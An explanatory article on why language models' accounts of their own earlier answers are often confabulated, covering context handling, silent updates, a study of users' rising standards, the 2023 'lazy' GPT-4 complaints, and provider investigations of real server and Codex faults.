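# Language models' explanations of their own past answers when their abilities seem to change

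## What a model can know about its earlier answers, and what can change around it

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and writes text in reply. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer these models to the public through apps and to programmers through APIs, which let other software send requests to a model. Users often complain that a model has stopped doing something it used to do, and many ask the model why. The model usually gives an explanation, but its reliability depends on what information the model had when it wrote the explanation and on what the provider may have changed since its earlier answers.

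Suppose a bookkeeper uploads a photograph of a printed expense table to an assistant on Monday, and it returns a spreadsheet. On Friday she uploads a photograph of another table, and the assistant replies that it cannot read images and never could. She asks why it managed on Monday. It might answer that a recent update removed the feature, or that Monday's figures must have come from text she typed in, and either answer would sound reasonable.

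### What happens when the user asks

The bookkeeper is using a deployed model, which is a language model as it runs in a product, together with its settings, instructions and tools. The model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns input text into output text. The harness is the software around the weights that builds the model's input, runs its tools and manages the conversation history.

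When she sends her question, the harness combines it with the system prompt (instructions that the provider or a developer places before the user's text), descriptions of the available tools, the earlier messages and any images, and passes all of this to the model. Together these make up the context, which is everything the model receives for producing its next answer. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares the context to a "working memory" and contrasts it with the much larger body of text that the model learned from in training.

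The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface is stateless by default, so a developer's program has to send the full conversation again with every request. Earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, according to the same documentation, because a developer can write them. The label "assistant" on Monday's message therefore marks a role in the conversation and doesn't prove that the model now reading the message wrote it.

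Sometimes a different model wrote the earlier answer. OpenAI removed its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* record that existing conversations continued automatically on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro. If a user then asked about an answer GPT-5.1 had given earlier in the chat, a newer model replied.

The model writes its reply in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. It uses its weights to calculate, from the context, a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The model generates its explanation of Monday's spreadsheet the same way it generated the spreadsheet, and no step in the process retrieves a record of what it computed on Monday.

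Instead, the model has only what the context still holds. That often excludes its reasoning trace, the text it wrote while working towards an answer. On Monday, before filling in any cells, the assistant might have written in its trace that the picture had failed to load and that it would use typical expenses. That line would answer the bookkeeper's question. But OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the company's reasoning models carry messages over from turn to turn and discard the reasoning, except during a series of tool calls. For gpt-oss, the models whose weights OpenAI publishes, the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* likewise tells developers to drop the reasoning once a final answer has followed it.

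Anthropic's interface keeps earlier reasoning by default for Opus models from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and for Sonnet models from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards, and strips it for older models in both lines. Developers can also choose to drop blocks of reasoning and continue, but Anthropic warns that "the model won't see those blocks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in the company's programming assistant, Claude Code, that deleted reasoning the company meant to keep in the spring of 2026.

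The user can rarely supply the missing reasoning. OpenAI does not show the raw reasoning but offers a summary on request. Anthropic's interface returns an empty reasoning field unless the request asks for a summary. In the blog post *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, a user describes opening the session logs on his own machine to inspect Claude's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text.

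A model can also lose access to parts of a long conversation. In compaction, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary so that work can continue within the context limit. Some chat apps drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option that lets developers clear old tool results before the prompt reaches the model. Suppose a separate text-recognition tool read Monday's photograph, and the harness has since cleared the tool's output. On Friday the model receives the finished spreadsheet but can't see where the figures came from. It could reasonably, but wrongly, infer that the user typed them in.

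All this assumes that the bookkeeper asks Friday's question in the same conversation. If she opened a new one, the model may have no record of Monday, only what she says about it. A product can add a memory, which saves notes about a user or looks up earlier chats and places what it finds in the context. The model then has a text about Monday, perhaps a single line saying that she converts expense tables, but still has no access to the event.

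A model can answer questions about a past conversation even when it has no record of one. In the AI Weirdness blog post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the writer asks ChatGPT to revisit an invented conversation from "last month" in which it urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. The writer complains that people, including journalists, treat a chatbot's explanation or apology as if it reflected on something in the past, when ChatGPT is simply good at producing apologies.

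### Where a self-report can come from

A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own abilities, past answers, reasons or internal state. It can come from three different sources, and readers can't tell which one from the wording.

One source of information about a model's earlier answers is the transcript. If Monday's exchange is still in the context, the model can read that the bookkeeper sent a picture and that a spreadsheet followed, and draw conclusions from that. For a long working session, this may be faster and more thorough than a person scrolling back. But the bookkeeper has the same transcript, so the model's conclusions from it deserve as much trust as those of a careful stranger who had read it.

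A model can also draw on information about itself from its training or system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the system prompt in the Claude apps includes up-to-date information, such as Anthropic's current models and products, but does not apply to the API. The same model may therefore describe itself more accurately in the app than in a developer's program. Training data includes a great deal of text about chatbots, much of it about older ones that could not take images, so a model that says "I cannot read images" could easily be repeating what it learned from that text. Providers try to correct such errors. In August 2026, OpenAI added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. But a statement that a model learned about itself in training can still be wrong for the product someone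 is using, even if it was accurate at the time.

The remaining source is introspection, in which a self-report is correct because it depends on the model's internal state rather than on visible text or something learned in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two cases that don't count as introspection. A model may correctly call itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) because it learned to say so in training, without examining its internal state. It may also work out that someone has tricked it into breaking its rules just by reading its own odd replies.

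A model may be able to introspect, in a limited sense, on an answer it gave days ago. When the harness resends Monday's conversation on Friday, the model computes internal values for each token. If the weights and the preceding context are unchanged, these values will be much the same as they were on Monday, and a new answer could in principle use them. If the provider has replaced the weights, or the harness has dropped the reasoning trace or compacted the history, the values reflect the changed model or context. An explanation based on them could then match the model's current state but be wrong about how it produced Monday's answer.

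When none of the three sources contains the cause, the model is likely to confabulate, which means giving a plausible explanation of its own behaviour that isn't based on knowledge of the cause. Confabulating doesn't imply lying, and the explanation can still be correct, because the model may guess the right cause.

A single reply can mix claims from different sources. Suppose the assistant answers, "I did produce a spreadsheet on Monday, but I'm a text-only model, so I must have guessed the figures." The first claim comes from the transcript, where the bookkeeper can check it in seconds. The claim to be text-only probably comes from training or the system prompt, and she can check it against the provider's documentation. "I must have guessed" is deduced from the other two claims and no longer follows if either is wrong. But she is most likely to believe this part, because it reads like a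 confession.

### Why a model cannot observe its own update

When a model's abilities appear to change, users seem quickest to suspect that the company changed something without telling them. A silent update is a change to a deployed model, or to anything around it, that users are not told about when it happens. A model cannot detect a silent update by introspection, however capable it is.

A model's reply can be modeled as a random draw from P(y | c, w, s), the probability of each possible reply y given the context c, the weights w and everything else about the service s. The last term includes the sampling settings, the reasoning effort (a setting that governs how much reasoning a model does before it answers), the filters, and the router that decides which model handles a request. Observing an update between Monday and Friday means finding that w or s has changed, which requires the values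 from both days. On Friday, the service runs with Friday's w and s, and the model can read only c. The provider may still have Monday's weights on disk, but Friday's computation doesn't use them. Even perfect introspection would therefore give the model facts only about its present state, with no earlier state to compare.

The transcript preserves a sample of the old behaviour, so the model can compare Monday's spreadsheet with what it would do now. This comparison gives evidence, sometimes good evidence, that something differs, but the bookkeeper already had that evidence, which is why she asked. The comparison also doesn't establish the cause, because invented figures look much the same in a transcript as real ones, and new weights can produce the same refusal as a new instruction in the system prompt.

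The model could also learn about the change from the system prompt, if the provider announces it there, or from release notes it finds by searching the web. It is then passing on an outside record, which the user can ask to see. Without such a record, the claim "I was updated this week" is no better supported than the bookkeeper's own suspicion, and if her question mentioned an update, the model may simply be repeating that suspicion.

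Some changes also happen entirely outside the model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* distinguishes the weights, which stay fixed for a given model ID, from the infrastructure that serves them, which can change. That infrastructure includes the router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and replies) and the sampling logic. If a previously stable model ID starts to behave differently, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update, in which case the weights that produce the explanation have not changed.

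So the user needs records that the model did not write. The most basic is the version name. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that the provider says will not change, whereas a product name or alias can point to different versions over time. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes OpenAI's 2023 reason for offering both: a new release improves on most measures but may do worse on some tasks, so developers can ask for "gpt-4-0314" instead of the generic "gpt-4". Anthropic has since dropped dates from its snapshot names, so from the Claude 4.6 generation on, an undated ID such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot. For earlier models on the same interface, the undated name is an alias that can move between versions.

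Other records exist for those who know where to look:

- OpenAI saves API responses for 30 days by default, and developers can view them in its logs, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*.
- Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of its apps, for some models with several dated entries, though the published text for current models covers only some of the chats that run with web search turned off.
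- Anthropic's *Models overview* states that all current Claude models accept images. If the bookkeeper's assistant ran on one of them, "I cannot read images" would be false of the model, whatever the app around it was doing.

These records are incomplete, and ordinary app users are the least able to work around the gaps. A developer receives the model's ID with every response. But in the spring of 2026, when ChatGPT subscribers reached the usage limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking, ChatGPT switched them to GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that OpenAI did not list in the menu. Release notes can also come late. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in two of its settings and, by mistake, lowered the "Extended" setting too. The release note explaining the mistake is dated February 4, 25 days later. A user who felt in mid-January that the model had become more careless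 may have been right, but the model could not have confirmed it.

### Seven explanations of Friday's reply

An update is only one candidate. At least seven explanations fit what the bookkeeper saw:

1. Monday's spreadsheet was a hallucination, that is, a false statement or invented result that a model presents as fact. The assistant never read the photograph and filled the cells with plausible expenses.
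2. Friday's denial is false. The assistant can read images, just as it could on Monday, and wrote that it cannot.
3. The weights changed. The provider pointed the product name at a new version, or the service sent Friday's request to a different model.
4. Something around the weights changed, such as a setting, the system prompt, a tool or the harness. The app may have stopped passing pictures on to the model.
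5. The prompt or the context changed. This would be a prompt effect, a difference in output that comes from wording, format or earlier conversation while the model stays the same.
6. Chance in sampling produced a different reply from the same odds.
7. The bookkeeper's standard rose. She was content on Monday with something that she would have rejected by Friday.

It is easy to underrate how often chance alone can make an assistant seem to lose an ability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that with this photograph and this wording the assistant goes ahead 97 times in 100 and denies that it can read images the other 3 times. Somebody who asks once on Monday and once on Friday has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing success followed by denial (0.97 × 0.03 = 0.029), even if nothing has changed. Among 100,000 people who did the same, roughly 2,900 would see it, and to each of them it would look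 as if the assistant had changed.

Providers can change these odds without changing the model's weights. In 2025, Anthropic lowered the default value of a sampling setting called top_p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models, according to its *Release Notes*. The setting ranks candidate tokens from most to least likely, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least top_p, and ignores the rest. For example, if the least likely token has a probability of 0.5 per cent, the others add up to 0.995, so that token could be drawn under the old default but not under the new one. Anthropic said the change was meant to improve answers and reduce tool errors.

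Most of the seven explanations can be true at once, and providers often bundle changes. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant without renaming it and, in the same release, removed canvas, a tool for writing and coding. A user who noticed a difference the next day could have been seeing the new version, the missing tool or both. Chance can combine with any of the other explanations, because a change of weights, settings or wording shifts the probabilities of different answers, and the model still samples from them. Chance is the whole explanation only if none of those changes is also a cause.

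The first two explanations can both be true, though often only one is. If the assistant had no access to images all week, it invented Monday's spreadsheet and Friday's reply was honest. But an assistant that can generally read images may have failed to open Monday's picture, made up the figures, and then on Friday denied an ability it has. Friday's reply also contains two claims. If the app stopped passing on pictures on Wednesday, "I cannot read images" is true in that app, but "I never could" is false.

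A rising standard cannot by itself explain a change from a spreadsheet to a flat refusal, but it can explain why the bookkeeper counts Monday as a success. If she only glanced at Monday's figures, she remembers being satisfied but does not yet know that the assistant read the table. She still has the photograph and the spreadsheet, and comparing them row by row would show her whether the assistant ever had the ability it seems to have lost. The assistant's explanation on Friday cannot establish this.

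## User complaints and the rising standards of the people who judge

Someone who writes that a model "got worse" is comparing a new answer with their memory of earlier answers, usually to other questions. The model, the questions or the person's idea of a good answer may have changed since then, and it's impossible to tell which from the complaint alone. In July 2023, when users were arguing over whether GPT-4 had declined, the programmer Simon Willison thought people were probably seeing more flaws "now that the novelty has worn off" (Willison, 2023, *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*). He also objected that developers couldn't build dependable software on a platform that kept changing without release notes.

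The study behind that argument found that two versions of ChatGPT's models, released three months apart, behaved differently. The newsletter AI Snake Oil replied that behaviour and capability differ, because a model can have a capability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt. Users likewise see a change in behaviour and infer a lost ability.

To test Willison's guess, someone had to hold the models still and watch the people.

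### A million votes on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor then votes that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway it. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, published a log of the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the 1,260,967 votes in that log that were cast between May 2023 and August 2024 and compared two fixed versions of models. A fixed version was either a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4-0613, or a model whose developers had published the weights. The study excluded 23 model names that could refer to a changing model.

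It describes each vote with three numbers. The first two, q_a and q_b, are how good the two answers seem to the voter, and the threshold r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. A "both are bad" vote means that max(q_a, q_b) < r, so even the better answer falls below the threshold. Suppose a voter thinks the answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10. With a threshold of 4 she picks the 6, but with a threshold of 7 she votes "both are bad", although she would still prefer the 6 if she had to choose.

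For a given pair of models, rejections can increase because voters raise their threshold or because they read more closely and notice more flaws. Chen and colleagues call either change becoming pickier. Rejections can also increase because the answers are worse, for instance if people send harder prompts or the site serves the models differently. Chen and colleagues devote much of the paper to testing that possibility.

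The study compared each pair only with itself at other dates and found that the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1 per cent, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs drew at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. Between those periods, the share rose in all fourteen pairs, and their combined share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent.

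Multiplying the monthly figure of 1.71 points by fifteen months gives a rise of about 26 points, but in the study's month-by-month estimates, August 2024 is only 17.8 points above May 2023. The monthly figure mostly describes 2024, when the climb was steeper, because voters cast 92 per cent of these votes that year.

Meanwhile, voters who did pick a winner kept picking the same models. The study rates each model's strength from its wins and losses, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend (0.00 points a month). The 95 per cent interval for its total change over those seven and a half months was −1.9 to +1.9 points, while rejections rose by about 14 points. Voters who had stopped paying attention would have picked the weaker model more often. The stronger model's share was less steady in 2023, falling by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when few people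 were voting on a small set of models.

The pool of voters also changed, and enthusiasts may have arrived before sceptics. Among the 24,508 voters whom the study followed for at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation. Each successive month's newcomers were also 1.25 points more likely to reject a given pair on their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had formed their standards outside the Arena.

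| Votes included, or adjustment made | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| All pairs of fixed models | 1.71 |
| January to August 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, topic, difficulty, length and number of turns | 1.57 |
| Easy English prompts, one turn | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | 1.41 |
| Models with published weights only | 2.12 |
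| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Only between changes to the site's voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |

Across the whole site, approval hardly rose as the models improved. A model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 per cent against one from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers in 19.4 per cent of votes at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end. Chen and colleagues attribute this to adaptation, meaning that people judge an answer against the quality they have grown used to from all the AI they have tried, and that this quality kept rising.

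The evidence that voters became pickier is better than the evidence that stronger models made them so. The average strength of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily fits the votes equally well. Seeing a strong model in one round didn't make a voter harsher in the next. Rejections rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived in May 2024 but fell by 1.3 when a new GPT-4 Turbo arrived in April.

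### Weak points in the evidence

The biggest gap is the prompts, because the log doesn't include their text. It records a prompt's language, its length and whether an automatic labeller tagged it as, say, complex or creative. Two requests to "fix my spreadsheet" could have identical tags even if one is far harder than the other. If people brought harder problems to the Arena over the year, the tags would capture only part of that change. All the recorded features of the prompts together explain about 2 per cent of the variation in votes within pairs. By the study's calculation, if unrecorded features mattered as strongly as recorded ones, the full set would have to explain about 23 per cent to account for the whole rise. Prompts are therefore unlikely to explain all of the rise, though they could explain some of it. The log also marks some prompts that recur often, and these come closest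 to a test that repeats the same questions every month. The estimate for them is 1.61 points, but there are so few votes that the interval includes zero.

Answers from models with fixed weights also changed over time. The study measured the length of answers from 40 such models and found only eight stable enough to pass its test. Claude 3 Opus's answers got about 3 per cent shorter each month, while those of Llama 3 70B, whose weights Meta publishes, got about 6 per cent longer. Researchers can't tell from the log whether the prompts or the way the models were run caused these changes. The flat ranking doesn't rule out a decline, because it would also stay flat if both models in a pair got worse together. The eight stable models provide better evidence, and rejections for pairs of them still rose by 1.16 points a month.

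The "same voter" means the same network address. Hundreds of people at an office or university can share one address, and someone who votes from home and then from a phone has two. A rise within one address could come partly from new people using it, and some voters who appear new had probably voted before from another address. The comparison of the same address on the same pair uses 11,642 votes from 1,292 addresses, out of nearly 400,000 that judged a fixed pair.

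The data end in August 2024, before reasoning models and coding agents came into wide use. Nobody has shown whether standards kept rising at that pace. The voters chose to spend time comparing chatbots, so they may have adapted faster than most people.

Even if every vote in the log is taken at face value, the study can't show that any particular complaint is mistaken. Among the fourteen long-lived pairs, rejections rose from 155 per 1,000 votes in 2023 to 233 in 2024. If the whole rise came from the voters, higher standards would account for 78 of those 233 rejections, about a third, but a single vote doesn't show whether it belongs to that third. The study also chose models that did not change, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT or Claude changes, and companies have confirmed real faults behind some later waves of complaints. Providers should expect complaints to climb somewhat over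 a year even with an unchanged model. A sudden burst in one week, or a complaint that a feature has stopped working, is much harder to attribute to rising standards.

Rising standards also limit what the model can explain. The user's threshold r does not appear in the context, so a model that accepts the complaint and gives reasons for its decline may be explaining a change that happened only in the user's standards.

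### The "lazy" GPT-4 of December 2023

The best-known wave of complaints produced thousands of reports but little useful evidence. In November 2023, users began to say that GPT-4 had become lazy, stopping partway through code or leaving comments with instructions to fill in the rest. In a November 28 post reproduced by Digital Trends, one user complained that a request for a table got the reply "Here's the first three lines." He also listed refusals to convert a file and to open a link, and blamed OpenAI's safety measures. He didn't include his prompts or any better answers from earlier.

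On December 8, the ChatGPT account on X replied, "[W]e haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional" (OpenAI, 2023). It added that model behaviour can be unpredictable and that the company was looking into a fix. Users asked how a model could change if nobody had changed it. In a follow-up that Search Engine Roundtable reprinted, OpenAI said it didn't mean that the model had "somehow changed itself". It explained that differences in behaviour can be subtle, and that when only some prompts get worse, customers and employees may take a long time to notice.

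The statement contradicts the complaints less than it seems to. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 Turbo on November 6 and, by its own account, last updated the model on November 11, so there was at least one update between October and late November for users to notice. OpenAI also referred only to "the model", which leaves open whether it had altered ChatGPT's system prompt or tools.

Replies to the post offered other theories. One person asked whether users' expectations had risen. Another wondered, half-jokingly, if the model had a kind of seasonal depression. The idea was that people slow down in December, and a model trained on human writing might imitate them if its prompt included the date. Its answers could then change without any change to its weights, because the date changes every day.

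Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested it. According to his summary, which Willison (2023) posted on December 11, he sent GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task over the API with two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December. The 477 May answers averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 December answers averaged 4,086, about 5 per cent fewer. By a standard test, a gap this large would occur less than once in four million trials if the date made no difference.

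CIO Dive reported that others had trouble reproducing the result, and DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reported that the researcher Ian Arawjo objected to Lynch's statistics. BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a rerun with 80 answers per month that gave a p-value of about 0.089, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. People took this as a failed replication, but the rerun was too small to be strong evidence either way. Lynch's figures imply that the length of individual answers varied by roughly 630 characters around the average. With that much variation, a test with 80 answers per month would give a p-value below 0.05 only slightly more than half the time, even if the gap of 212 characters were real.

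A more basic weakness of Lynch's experiment is that he used only one task. Repeating it 477 times measures precisely how the date affected that task, but doesn't show whether the date affects others. A 5 per cent cut in length is also much less severe than a table that stops after three lines. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the winter-break idea unproven at the time, and these tests have not proved it.

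Paul Gauthier, who develops a programming assistant called Aider, took a more useful approach. He saved a set of 89 tasks that tended to make the model leave code out, and checked automatically whether the code was complete. In Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, he reports that the November snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo scored 20 per cent when it had to write its changes in Aider's usual format and 61 per cent in a different one. Changing the prompt therefore had a large effect even though the model had stayed the same. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 scored 26 and 59 per cent, even though 28 per cent of the tasks were too long for it to read. The June model did better by about five tasks in the usual format, but changing the format affected the scores far more than changing the model.

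One reply to OpenAI's post recommended telling ChatGPT "I don't have fingers" to make it write everything out. Gauthier also used the saved tasks to test a similar prompt, which said that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000. Scores fell in both formats.

On January 25, 2024, OpenAI released a new snapshot that it said was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'" (*New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). The company evidently believed there was a problem, but The Decoder noted that it gave no details of the fix. Gauthier ran his tasks again, and Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that the January model scored better than November's in the old format, scored worse in the new one, and was lazier overall. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless announced that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy", as *Sam Altman says ChatGPT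 'should now be much less lazy!'* (Nagpaul, 2024) reported in February. In April, Aider (2024) found the next version, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, more prone to lazy coding than the earlier previews.

Lynch and Gauthier tested the API, while most complaints were about ChatGPT, which had its own system prompt and tools. Using the Arena log, Chen and colleagues list the November snapshot among the eight models whose answers stayed stable in length from November 2023 to August 2024. However, a straight-line trend over nine months would not show a dip in December, and OpenAI never published a cause.

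### What makes a complaint informative

Gauthier could say something definite about laziness because he had kept the questions. An ordinary user can run a smaller test by saving a prompt that got a good answer, along with its attachments, custom instructions, earlier messages and anything else sent with it. Resending all of this in a new conversation keeps a refusal in the current chat from influencing the reply. If the answer is good again, a later, worse answer was probably due to its prompt, the conversation or chance.

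The old output matters because the user remembers it as judged by an earlier, lower standard. If Monday's answer was saved, the user can compare it with today's answer and judge both by today's standard. It's even better if a colleague chooses between them without knowing which is which. In the Arena data, people's choices between two answers held steady through 2024 while their willingness to accept either one fell, so asking which answer is better is safer than asking whether an answer is good enough. If the colleague can't tell old from new, the user has no evidence of a decline on that task.

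If a complaint includes a date, other people can check it against release notes. A complaint of "worse since about November 12," rather than "lazier lately," would have led readers to OpenAI's update of November 11. The version name helps for the same reason, if the product shows it.

Then the failure has to repeat. Suppose the bookkeeper sends Monday's photograph ten more times and the assistant refuses every time. If its chance of success never changed, one success followed by ten failures would occur at most 3.5 per cent of the time, whatever that chance was. That suggests a change, but thousands of people use these products, and some will see such a run by luck. Older successes would strengthen her case more than further failures would. With five saved successes followed by five failures, the figure drops to at most one in 1,024. She has to count every attempt, including any that worked.

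Smaller changes take more testing to detect. Ten attempts can reveal a flat refusal, but Lynch needed 954 answers to measure a 5 per cent difference in length on one task. A complaint that answers have become slightly blander is almost impossible for one person to test, even if it is true.

A user can show that the service now behaves differently on a task if they have a saved prompt, an old answer, dates and a failure that repeats. Finding out why usually requires the provider's records of what it changed and when.

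## What companies found when they investigated complaints

Providers rarely publish the results of such investigations, but Anthropic has done so twice and OpenAI once, each time after weeks of complaints that a model had got worse. Anthropic's first investigation, in 2025, covered its Claude models in general. The other two covered coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a model reads and edits a user's files and runs commands to complete a task. The engineers found real faults each time, and neither company attributed any of them to new weights.

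### Three bugs on Anthropic's servers

Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in the systems that run the models.

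The first was a routing error. Anthropic had set up separate servers for an upcoming version of its service that would accept a context of a million tokens. From August 5, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to those servers by mistake and got worse answers, though Anthropic doesn't explain why they were worse. The error affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, sent more of them to the wrong servers. The share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on August 31.

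About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A small share of requests can affect that many people. If every request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30 per cent chance of having at least one misrouted. The chances weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", and follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. One developer could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague using the same product noticed nothing. Misrouting also varied by seller, peaking at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

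The second bug came from a faulty configuration that Anthropic installed August 25 on servers with TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear in that context. An answer to an English question could have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic says only that a "small subset" of users might have seen such a greeting.

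The third bug affected the choice of tokens. Before sampling a token, the software has to find the most probable candidates, and Claude is so large that the probabilities are spread over many chips. Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the leading candidates quickly but may make small errors among the least likely ones. Under certain conditions, the shortcut returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. For example, a model completing the sentence "The capital of France is" might give "Paris" a probability of 95 per cent (an invented figure). If "Paris" drops off the list, the software has to pick from the candidates that shared the other 5 per cent, so the reader gets the wrong city even though the model's weights worked correctly.

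An earlier workaround had hidden this bug in approximate top-k. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is, was zero. The chips did some of the arithmetic with 16 bits and some with 32, so two steps could rank different tokens first. Engineers added the workaround to deal with this, and removed it in late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), when they fixed the mismatch itself.

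Whether the bug appeared depended on how many requests a server handled together, and even on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on Claude Opus 3 because users' complaints about that model were consistent with it. The company couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too.

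Anthropic's own tests missed these problems partly because it relied on automatically scored evaluations with noisy results. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not lower the score. Engineers couldn't freely read the bad conversations, because Anthropic's privacy rules limit access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing error would show up.

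A user who asked Claude that week why it had written a Thai word would have got little help, because the word appeared in the conversation as part of Claude's message and nothing in the text marked it as a server error.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, on September 15, 2025, and complaints that Codex had got worse increased around that time. In one forum post about the model, *Severe regression in GPT-5 Codex performance*, a developer at a pharmaceutical company describes preparing a demonstration for management. The developer writes that an OpenAI update the day before had slowed steps from two minutes to twenty.

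OpenAI's staff had seen nothing wrong in their own use or in their main product figures, but the company assigned engineers to investigate the complaints full time. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, published the results on October 31 in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025). The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, and blamed a combination of smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour.

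To find the problems behind users' complaints, OpenAI's engineers changed the feedback command so they could trace a complaint to the exact machine involved. All OpenAI employees switched to the setup that customers used. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off, and sorted through over 100 reported issues a day.

Hardware caused some of the problems. OpenAI's engineers trained statistical models to relate Codex's user retention to the model, software version, time of day, type of machine and other details of users' requests. They also ran evaluations on each type of machine. Older machines did slightly worse, so OpenAI took them out of service. Tibo doesn't say how large the difference was or what share of requests those machines handled. The retention figures are weak evidence by themselves, since people stop using a product for many reasons.

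Compaction probably affected more people. In a long session, Codex may have to compact the conversation several times, and each new summary may be partly a summary of the last one. OpenAI confirmed in its evaluations that results got worse with each additional compaction. The share of sessions that used compaction had also been growing, so average results could decline even if neither the model nor the compaction software changed.

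The team also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model can produce so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced token sequences that were unusual for the model, and the model sometimes changed language mid-sentence. In Tibo's example, an English explanation of some code ends in Korean. OpenAI estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Anthropic's users had seen foreign words in their answers two months earlier for a different reason, so even this distinctive symptom isn't enough to identify the cause.

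Other complaints resulted from the model's habits. When an edit to a file failed, GPT-5-Codex sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which could cause problems if it was interrupted halfway. It also retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits, and Tibo notes that OpenAI had designed it to be persistent. People could have started noticing these habits even if the model had always had them.

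The team also ruled out several possible causes. It compared the raw tokens that reached the model across months of API versions and found two extra line breaks around the tool description, which it judged harmless. It tested two months of prompt changes, the web search option, and every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards, and found no decline.

OpenAI ran the tests of old versions on its current servers, so they could show whether the program on the user's computer had got worse, but not whether the model or the servers had changed since September. OpenAI had told developers, in a September 23 note added to *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), that GPT-5-Codex's "underlying model snapshot will be regularly updated". Tibo doesn't say whether OpenAI updated it during the weeks of complaints. The finding that there was no single cause doesn't rule out that OpenAI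 had changed the model's weights without changing its name, or that users' standards had risen.

### The fault that the search missed

The Codex command-line program, which OpenAI had ruled out as a cause, contained a serious fault. The program runs on the user's computer and starts other programs, called subprocesses, for tasks such as running Python code. A subprocess normally inherits environment variables, which are named settings that can specify where to find the libraries it needs. From version 0.43.0, released on October 1, 2025, Codex deleted some of these settings as soon as it started, as a security measure. Programs that depended on them couldn't find their fast mathematics libraries or the software for the graphics card, and often switched to something much slower without reporting an error.

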